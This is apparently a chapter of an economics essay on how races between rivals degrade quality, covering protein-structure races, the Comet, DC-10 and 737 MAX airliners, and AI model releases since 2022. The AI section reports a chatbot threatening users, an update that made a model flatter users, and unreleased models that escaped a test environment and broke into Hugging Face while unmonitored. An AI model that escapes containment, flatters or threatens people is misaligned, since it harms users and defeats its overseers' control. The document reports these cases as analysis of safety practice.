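Hill and Stein avoided this problem with a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project, varied the description at random, and received 309 complete answers. Respondents who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a competitor at 72%, compared with 57% for those expecting a lesser one. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was very unlikely. An index of the checks they planned before submitting was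 3.4% lower when a rival was likely, and the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating key experiments or adding new ones.

The answers were hypothetical, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey. The predicted cut in checking is also small compared with the cut in time, so much of the lost quality may come from less work on the experiments themselves. In a wider survey with 8,237 responses, scientists in every field said they would work faster against a likely rival, and in most fields they also said they would do fewer checks. Importance affected expected competition most in structural biology, where everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved.

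### What coming second costs

How much a scientist should rush depends on what the loser gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished before either structure became public. The losers could no longer change much, and the teams' reputation and experience did little to predict who won, so comparing winners with losers is fairly reliable.

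Losing papers received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from publication in less prominent journals, and among papers in the same journal it was 4%. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for novices. Such lasting effects can intensify each race, because Matsushima shows that players act earlier when winning one contest makes them more likely to enter the next.

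Scientists overestimate both how much they lose when a rival publishes first and how likely that is to happen. In a survey of 822 authors, the average estimate of the citation penalty was 59%. The average estimate of the chance of being beaten between submission and publication was 27%, but the actual figure was about 3%.

The first of these errors alone could cause much of the rushing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a structure's quality after m months of work is 1 − e^(−m/6), where 1 is the best possible, and the scientist discounts the future at 1% a month. A rival exists with probability one half and is equally likely to have started at any time within a year before or after the scientist did. If both plan to work equally long, the risk of being overtaken in any one month is 0.5/24, or 2.1%. In the model from *Race to the Bottom*, the scientist stops when

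proportional monthly gain in quality = discount rate + (monthly risk × credit lost by coming second) ÷ expected credit.

Credit is measured as a share of the winner's. Without a rival, the scientist works for 17.2 months and reaches a quality of 0.94. The true penalty of 21% shortens the work to 15.1 months and lowers quality to 0.92. With the 59% penalty that scientists expect, the work lasts 12.3 months and quality falls to 0.87. In this example, telling scientists the true penalty would remove more than half of the rushing.

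Real scientists also risk being overtaken before they finish, which the 21% figure doesn't cover. Hill and Stein found that teams overtaken at this stage took 1.4 years longer to deposit their structures than teams overtaken later, and often broadened their papers or built on the winner's result.

### When others redo the work

Rushed work does little harm if others can improve it with little effort. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. A protein structure is different, because improving it usually means growing new crystals. If a careful structure takes a year and a rushed one takes six months, a second team that wants the careful version must still work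 for a year, so the two teams together spend eighteen months on what one could have done in twelve.

Other scientists eventually closed about 75% of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality that Hill and Stein estimate the structural genomics groups would have achieved, by depositing new structures of the same proteins. Assuming each structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the cost per structure is also uncertain. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

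The upper figures include every repeated structure, even those that brought no improvement. The lowest figure includes only repeats that improved the quality, but it still assumes that nobody would have done these repeats without racing. X-ray equipment has improved greatly since 1971, so scientists would have redone some old structures anyway.

Whether racing hurts users depends on what they need. A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, and racing delivers it perhaps four months sooner. Designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss a common threshold for that detail, and about 45% miss the matching threshold for how well the structure fits the experimental data. The first improved version takes 3.1 years to appear on average, so drug designers may wait years for a better structure because a laboratory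 rushed to publish a few months earlier. But competition may also draw effort and talented people into science, and Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition would be best.

Crystallographers who had crystallised a protein once announced it, often in print, and by custom others then left the protein alone. Several teams could try to grow crystals, which was an uncertain step, and the one that succeeded could take its time over the rest of the work. Revealing progress makes a race shorter in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, but here it could end the rush because others respected the announcer's exclusive claim. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. To reduce the harm of losing a race, *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have since promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published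 similar results shortly before.

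## Airliners from the Comet to the 737 MAX: schedule pressure from a rival

Aircraft makers can't keep their projects secret as crystallographers do, because airlines order new models years before they can fly them. Each maker therefore knows roughly when its rival will deliver. A maker can also use extra time to build a better aircraft, so the second to deliver may still succeed. People have blamed haste for fatal accidents to the de Havilland Comet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX, but the records support that claim much more strongly for some of these aircraft than for others.

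### The Comet

In 1939 the American Douglas DC-3 carried 90% of the world's airline passengers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*. After the war the British company de Havilland, which had experience with jet engines from its fighters, decided that building another conventional airliner would be a mistake. In September 1946 it began designing a jet, the Comet. The state airline BOAC and the British government ordered it in January 1947 without waiting for a prototype, which let de Havilland prepare its factory early. On 2 May 1952 a BOAC Comet left London for Johannesburg on the world's first scheduled jet passenger service.

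The Comet flew over 100 miles an hour faster than any propeller airliner. To burn fuel economically, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice the usual height. Its cabin pressure there was about 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, roughly one and a half times the difference in other airliners. Each flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then released it. Repeated often enough, this can crack metal under loads far too small to break it in a single flight, a process engineers call fatigue.

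On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet services at once. Engineers from the airline, the maker and the Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness rules for the government, searched for the cause. They thought fire was the most likely, and modified every part they suspected. On 23 March, with the cause still unknown, the minister responsible let Comets carry passengers again. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

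A court of inquiry reported the following year, in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955). Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, had put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, from a crack that began at the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 flights, but structures built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine. The court concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of the Elba aircraft. The engineers had too little wreckage from the Naples aircraft to be sure, but thought the same explanation fitted.

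### Whether de Havilland rushed

The evidence suggests that de Havilland did not rush the Comet's design. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and de Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. In 1953, after engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in cabins, the company pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before a crack opened at a window corner, and took this as proof that the cabin would last a long time.

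That test was misleading because de Havilland had earlier loaded the same section to double pressure, which permanently stretched the metal around the windows and relieved the stress there. Aircraft in service had not had that treatment, so their cabins wore out much sooner. The court found no negligence. It said that until about the middle of 1952 the industry had not realised that cabins needed more protection against fatigue than the ordinary strength rules gave. Another year of the same tests would probably have left de Havilland just as confident.

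The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is a better candidate. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, told him that nobody had found a cause and that the Elba crash might share one with an earlier Comet loss near Calcutta. It still saw no reason for special restrictions, because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Naval ships were still lifting wreckage from the sea bed. The front of the cabin reached the engineers on 15 April, a week after the second crash, and the tank test revealed the cause in June.

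Hindsight makes that choice look worse than it was. In March the investigators expected to recover far less wreckage than they eventually did, and they turned their attention to the cabin mainly because the second crash resembled the first. Nobody at the inquiry suggested that anyone had knowingly taken unnecessary risks. But the minister and his advisers treated the lack of a known cause as a reason to fly. A longer wait would have cost BOAC money, but de Havilland would have kept its lead because no American jet airliner had yet flown.

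De Havilland had something to gain by moving first, but no rival was close enough to make it hurry the way the two hospitals hurried to buy scanners. Boeing's prototype first flew in July 1954, and the 707 that followed entered service in 1958.

By 1958 de Havilland had redesigned the Comet, and BOAC was racing to fly it across the Atlantic before the American airline Pan Am began its own service with the Boeing 707. Key.Aero's *BOAC Comet* recounts that the aircraft that made one of the first crossings first flew on 27 July 1958 and reached BOAC on 12 September. BOAC opened the service on 4 October, and Pan Am followed about three weeks later. Being first this time brought almost no benefit. The 707 carried more than three times as many passengers as the original Comet, and Boeing built 855 of them. According to Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet*, de Havilland built 114 Comets of all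 versions, and most orders for early jets went to the 707 and the Douglas DC-8.

### Arriving later with a better product

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the machine gets cheaper over time but its quality doesn't improve. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, study two firms that each launch a product once. Each product improves until its launch and then stays the same. When both firms are selling, their profits depend only on the difference in quality between the two products.

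Suppose two makers are each developing a jet whose quality starts at zero and rises by one point a year. A maker alone in the market earns 10 a year for each point of quality. When the second maker launches, it earns 18 a year for each point by which its jet is better than the first, and the first maker stops earning anything. Both discount the future at 10% a year.

As with the hospitals, the analysis starts with the second maker's decision. Another year of development widens its quality lead but delays all its income. One more year would raise its yearly profit by about a fifth if its lead is five points, which is worth the wait, but by a tenth if its lead is ten points, which the discount rate cancels. The second maker therefore launches ten years after the first, regardless of when the first launched.

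The first maker, expecting ten years alone, faces the same trade-off and launches in year 10. It earns 100 a year until year 20, when the second maker launches a jet twice as good and earns 180 a year from then on. Valued at year 0, going first is worth 233 and going second 244. Neither maker wants to launch before year 10, because going second is worth more than going first at every earlier date. Dutta and his co-authors call this outcome a maturation equilibrium. The first maker gets the full value of its time alone, and neither maker wastes anything on a race.

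Now suppose the better jet brings in only 12 a year per point. Going first becomes the better position from year 7 onward, so the makers race. The first launch comes in year 7 with a jet of 7 points instead of 10, and each maker is worth 220. With these numbers, the race disappears only if the later, better jet is very profitable, bringing in more than about 17.2 a year per point.

Dutta and colleagues give an example in which customers differ in how much they care about quality, and a maturation equilibrium exists only if they differ enough. Their formulas imply that the least interested customer must value quality less than 3.4% as much as the keenest. A second maker then competes so little for the same buyers that it can take its time.

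Their model explains part of what happened to the Comet. The 707 came six years later, was bigger and better, and earned far more. But the model has no accidents, and its first maker never has to withdraw its product. According to New Atlas, de Havilland lost more than four years to the crashes, time it might have used to answer Boeing with a larger aircraft. Boeing could also read the court's published findings on the crashes, whereas in the model neither firm learns anything from the other's launch.

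The same authors also consider a newcomer competing with an established firm that, like the older disk-drive makers, has existing sales to lose and so prefers to launch later. If the established firm's current profits are large, the newcomer goes first. This resembles the position around 1950, when American airlines were doing well with propeller aircraft and saw little reason to pay for fuel-hungry jets. If those profits are small, the newcomer can deliberately let its own best launch date pass. The established firm then concludes that the newcomer means to come second, so it launches first and earns less.

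### The DC-10 and the TriStar

In the late 1960s American airlines wanted a wide-bodied aircraft smaller than Boeing's 747. McDonnell Douglas launched the DC-10 and Lockheed the L-1011 TriStar within weeks of each other in early 1968. Both had three engines, and they looked so alike that passengers had trouble telling them apart. As in the van example, both companies had entered the same market, and neither would leave.

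The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, almost nine months before the TriStar. Much of that lead was luck, because Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, had gone bankrupt that February. Lockheed survived only with a government guarantee for $250 million of loans. It built 250 TriStars, about half the number it needed to break even. It lost about $2.5 billion and stopped making airliners. McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers. If the two companies had similar costs, their combined sales were enough for only one aircraft to be profitable.

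The DC-10's weakness was a cargo door. Many aircraft doors close from the inside, so cabin pressure holds them shut, but this one opened outward and depended on its latches. An electric motor closed the latches. A handler then pushed down an outside handle, which slid a lockpin behind each latch and closed a small vent in the door. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins would not fit, the handle would stay up and the open vent would stop the cabin from pressurising. Douglas had added the vent after a ground test in 1970 blew a door open and collapsed the floor above it.

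On 12 June 1972 a handler in Detroit had to use his knee to force down the handle of a DC-10's cargo door. The aircraft took off with the door's latches not fully closed, and at 11,750 feet, near Windsor in Ontario, the door tore away. The cabin floor above the door collapsed onto the control cables running through it. The crew had little control but landed safely, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

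Tests for the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) showed how each safeguard had failed. A push of about 120 pounds bent the linkage enough to close the handle with the pins out of place. The same bending could switch off the warning light in the cockpit. A nylon baggage curtain could seal the open vent well enough for the cabin to reach a pressure difference of about 5 pounds per square inch, more than the door's fastenings could bear.

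### The warning after Windsor

On 6 July 1972 the safety board recommended a door lock that would close only with its pins in place, and vents between the cabin and the hold to protect the floor if the hold lost pressure. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours, but that full venting might not be feasible.

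His own regional staff had begun to prepare an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. He stopped it after speaking to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, according to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019). Airlines did not have to follow the manufacturer's service bulletins. Two weeks before the Windsor accident, Douglas had recommended heavier wiring for the latch motors because three airlines had reported failures. American Airlines, whose aircraft lost its door at Windsor, had not made the change.

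That same summer Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, warned his managers to expect the loss of aircraft unless the design changed. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, they decided that McDonnell Douglas must already know and did not pass the warning on.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 flying from Paris to London lost its cargo door at about 11,000 feet. French investigators noted that the floor carried a heavier load than at Windsor. It collapsed, and the crew could not regain control. The aircraft hit a forest at Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The investigators' summary, BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, describes the modifications after Windsor as insufficient, and incomplete on this aircraft. The investigators recommended mandatory orders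 wherever safety was at stake. Their full report, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*, said that the dangers had been plain since Windsor and that "no efficacious corrective action had followed".

None of these findings shows that Douglas designed a bad door because Lockheed was close behind. The failure to repair the door quickly is better documented, and rivalry could have contributed to it. The TriStar had been carrying passengers for only seven weeks when the Windsor door came off, and a public directive against the DC-10 would have helped Lockheed's salesmen because, unlike a general safety rule, it would have burdened only Douglas's aircraft. This is an inference about motive, which the Windsor investigators did not examine.

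### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to Airbus. On 1 December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, its existing A320 with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing's competing 737 dated from the 1960s. In February 2011 Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said the company would build an entirely new aircraft, which could not have arrived much before the end of the decade.

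In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing order was for a 737 with new engines that Boeing had not yet decided to make. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, on 30 August. The A320neo entered service in January 2016. The FAA certified the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original 737 in March 2017, and it entered service that May.

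The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in steep climbs and turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

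On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times a false sensor reading had set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots fought it. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

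Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the MCAS software's reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS, and the American safety board objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

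### Pressure on the programme

The Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months before publishing *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five causes from the report, starting with production pressures. The others include faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a culture of concealment. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* quotes the staff's description of "numerous oversight lapses and accountability gaps" at the FAA.

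The strongest evidence of commercial pressure dates from years before the crashes, so it is not a product of hindsight. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's result.

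These documents show pressure to keep the MAX similar to the old 737 so that airlines could adopt it cheaply, but they are weaker evidence that engineers ran out of time. Boeing took five years and nine months from approving the MAX to its first passenger flight, about as long as de Havilland took over the Comet. Boeing told the *New York Times* in 2019 that a process lasting several years could hardly be called rushed. When the committee published its findings, Boeing said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, and had made fundamental changes. A panel advising the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would not have made it safer.

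Airbus led and Boeing responded, which does not fit the simplest preemption model, where the leader hurries and the follower can take its time. Boeing had announced a plan close to the maturation strategy, to build a better aircraft some years later, but American Airlines' order led it to drop that plan.

The model of Dutta and his colleagues can show why if we also assume that airlines that buy the first jet keep it for decades, so the second maker loses 10% of its remaining customers each year it waits. Its best delay then drops from ten years to five, and its lead in quality halves. This pressure, called business stealing in the hospital study, can hurry the follower as much as the leader.

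Airbus benefited from moving first, and in October 2025 its A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered jet airliner in history. Boeing's accidents also contributed to Airbus's gain.

### What the MAX cost

In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines. That was before customers cancelled hundreds of orders during the pandemic and before most of the legal settlements.

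In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. This included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, and later that year the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department accepted a new $1.1 billion agreement without a guilty plea, and in November the judge dismissed the case. He criticised the agreement but said he had no power to block it.

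The only person to stand trial on criminal charges, a former Boeing test pilot, was acquitted in 2022. That year Boeing paid $200 million to settle a regulator's claim that it had misled investors. In November 2025 the first civil jury to reach a verdict over the Ethiopian crash awarded one victim's family $28 million. After the 2024 blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

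### Certification, liability and reputation

Losses on this scale should make a company careful, but only to the extent that its managers perceive the risk. Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX by the time of the crashes. If avoiding simulator training had been worth $1 million on each plane, as it was on Southwest's, the total would have been $5 billion. A company that cared only about money would give that up only if it thought skipping the training raised the chance of an $18.6 billion disaster by more than 27 percentage points. Managers who trusted the four-second assumption would have estimated a much smaller increase. De Havilland's engineers likewise believed they had proved their cabin safe.

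De Havilland suffered more from its damaged reputation than Boeing did. The Comet's customers could wait for American jets, whereas airlines that wanted to leave the MAX faced a queue of several years at Airbus. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the parent company of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. The damage can also spread beyond the company that caused it. During the Comet inquiry, the future of jet travel itself was in doubt.

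Certification acts before an accident, and if it holds back every rival equally, it can also remove the reward for hurrying. In the hospital example, a rule against buying a scanner before year 6.6 would give each hospital an average payoff of about 45, instead of the 28.8 it gets from racing, and neither hospital would have to trust the other.

Delaying all the competitors does not always help them. In the aircraft example where the makers race, a regulator that refused any jet below ten points would postpone the first launch from year 7 to year 10. Passengers would get a better first jet, but the second launch would also slip by three years, and the two makers' combined value would fall from 439 to 395.

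Real certification also doesn't affect all designs equally, as a fixed date would. A maker that modifies an old design can apply to amend its existing certificate, which takes less work than certifying a new aircraft. That route favoured a re-engined A320 and a re-engined 737 over the new aircraft that Boeing had first planned, and the closer the MAX stayed to the old model, the more work it saved.

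In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical software to the FAA. The law also barred the agency, after two years, from certifying an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two later versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from the other MAX versions would itself create risks, and suggested that it might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for both, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet.

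## AI model releases since 2022: do companies deploy too early?

When AI chatbots first reached a mass public in 2022, each company chose its own release date, since no regulator had to approve chatbots as the FAA approves an airliner. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. Before releasing a new model, a company's staff and outside testers try to make it misbehave and check whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon. A rival's progress gives the company a reason to shorten this testing.

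### ChatGPT and the replies to it

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said it had begun offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's managers told staff to release a chatbot quickly, because some of them feared that a competitor would do so before OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was ready, according to the *New York Times*. ChatGPT, which used an older model, went online on 30 November. It had a million users within five days and, by one estimate, 100 million by the end of January. The *Atlantic* later reported that the competitor rumoured inside OpenAI was Anthropic. Anthropic was holding back, but OpenAI did not know this and so was not reassured.

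Google had chatbots similar to ChatGPT that it had not opened to the public. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and on 6 February 2023 it announced Bard. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google said the mistake showed why rigorous testing mattered. Bloomberg reported that an employee who had tried Bard before it opened to the public in March had called it worse than useless and asked managers not to launch it. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

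Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Within ten days the chatbot had produced threats against some users and messages urging a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited each conversation to five questions. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so fast.

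These releases were hurried, but they did little lasting harm. Microsoft took ten days to restrict its Bing chatbot, while regulators grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, so releasing a model early does less damage than releasing an aircraft early. OpenAI also argues that gradual public release exposes problems that laboratory tests miss.

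### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* reported that the safety team had about a week to test the model, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that it had released the update because users in a trial liked it, even though some expert testers had felt something was wrong. More testing time would not have helped much, since OpenAI already had that warning. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility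 for his death.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had six months to examine GPT-4 were getting only days with newer models. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company can now improve models more often without a major new training run. To keep up, it has built automated tests, which it uses alongside slower examinations by experts. Automation can speed up checks for anticipated dangers, but it helps less with abilities that nobody expected.

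Several companies also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first report about three weeks later, saying that the release had been experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's safety tests until people are already using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

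Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". OpenAI postponed advertising and other projects to focus on ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 ten days later. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, managers overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. OpenAI said that it had been preparing GPT-5.2 for months and that the code red had not determined the release date.

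In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI set off a rush with its Kimi K3 model, which ranked third on a widely used index of AI performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that American companies responded with rapid releases. Moonshot had too few computers to meet demand and had to stop taking new subscribers for a time.

The most serious incident that month happened during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, with some safeguards switched off, when the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the main model responsible because it had underestimated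 what the model could do.

### What being first earns

ChatGPT's early release brought OpenAI users and, soon afterwards, investment. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in the company, reportedly worth $10 billion. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. A company with many users also collects data on how people use its model, which can help it build the next one. A well-known product may attract researchers too, though that effect is hard to measure.

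Many users keep the product they tried first but also use others. In a survey of AI chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 8.6% of ChatGPT's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31.1% of Claude's. This fits with ChatGPT being the assistant most people try first. But 82.4% of respondents used at least two assistants. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, so this share is probably lower among the general public.

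Companies also rarely switch suppliers of language models. In one year, only 11% of the business teams covered by *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) did so, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. OpenAI's share of business spending on these models still fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Shares can shift this way with little switching because businesses tend to add suppliers rather than replace them, and total spending grew quickly. The spending estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large. Anthropic does not seem to have lost its place in the market by holding Claude back in 2022.

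In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. Use of each of three new models jumped on release and settled within a few weeks, but a new version of Claude drew its users mainly from the previous version. The new version stayed popular even though a Google model cost less than half as much per unit of text and scored 73% on a coding test, compared with Claude's 60%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and users of role-playing apps, so this evidence covers only part of the market.

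Fast imitation has shortened technical leads. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. These figures come from tests of hacking ability and may not hold for other skills.

Market prices give some evidence of which leads investors expect to last. Before Kimi K3, the best open-weight model came from the Chinese company Zhipu. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Zhipu's shares fell 35%, while futures tied to OpenAI fell 5% and those tied to Anthropic fell 2%. Taboga argues that a company can survive the arrival of an equally good model if it has an established product, a sales network and customers who would find it troublesome to leave, but not if it sells little besides its model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the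 futures are thinly traded and other news, including war between the United States and Iran, also moved markets on those days.

*Racing to Release* (2026) studied developers who adapt open models and share the results on Hugging Face. It found that the later a developer released an adapted version, the fewer "likes" it received, after allowing for how promising the version was. Likes are worth much less than paying customers, but they give developers who want recognition a reason to hurry.

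### A small prize and a lot of haste

A short lead is worth less than a long one, so one might expect fast imitation to cure companies of rushing. An invented example shows why it may not. Two companies finish training similar chatbots on the same day. A company that released at once would expect to lose $160 million to failures, through lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Every four weeks of testing halve that figure, and every week of testing costs $3.5 million in sales. After t weeks of testing, the total cost in millions of dollars is

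160 × 2^(−t/4) + 3.5t.

The total is lowest after about 12 weeks, at $62 million, of which $20 million comes from expected failures. A company without a rival would release then.

Suppose the first company to release also wins loyal customers worth $20 million. The other company then has no reason to hurry, so it tests for the full 12 weeks. As with the hospitals, competition to be first brings the first release forward until the losses from releasing early cancel out the prize, at 5.4 weeks. The expected cost of failures triples to $63 million, and each company loses $62 million, the same as if there were no loyal customers to win.

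If imitation cuts the value of the lead from $20 million to $5 million, the first release comes after 8.3 weeks. The release is still more than half as early as it would be with a $20 million lead, because a company near its best release date loses almost nothing by moving a few days earlier, so even a small gain from being first can lead it to do so.

The second company may also hurry, as Google did with Bard. If a rival's launch doubles the cost of each further week of testing to $7 million, the second company releases in week 8 instead of week 12. Coming second is then worse, so companies compete harder to be first and the first release moves up to week 3.

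All these dates are based only on each company's own losses. If failures also did equal harm to the public, the best date for everyone together would be week 16. The example also leaves out failures large enough to hurt both companies, whichever one caused them.

### The clause about rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. The first version, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is released, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development.

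Under Section 4.3, if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

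The argument for the clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release, is that safeguards achieve less once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. An attacker whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the other one. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025), including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, saw the clause as another step in a race. Its conditions prevent OpenAI's safeguards from falling below those of its least careful competitor, but allow them to come close. The test of overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI compares the risk it adds with a level that the rival's release has already raised. If several companies reason this way, each can add a little risk that looks small beside the total.

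On the other hand, a company has more to gain by skipping safeguards if it expects OpenAI to spend months on them, because its lead would last longer than if OpenAI could respond quickly. In the hospital example, both hospitals could decide to wait if each were certain that the other would soon follow. Nobody has shown that AI companies reason this way about the clause.

Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework includes the risk from other companies' models among the factors its internal safety advisers consider when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are enough. A rival's release can therefore influence a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, which Section 4.3 would require it to announce publicly.

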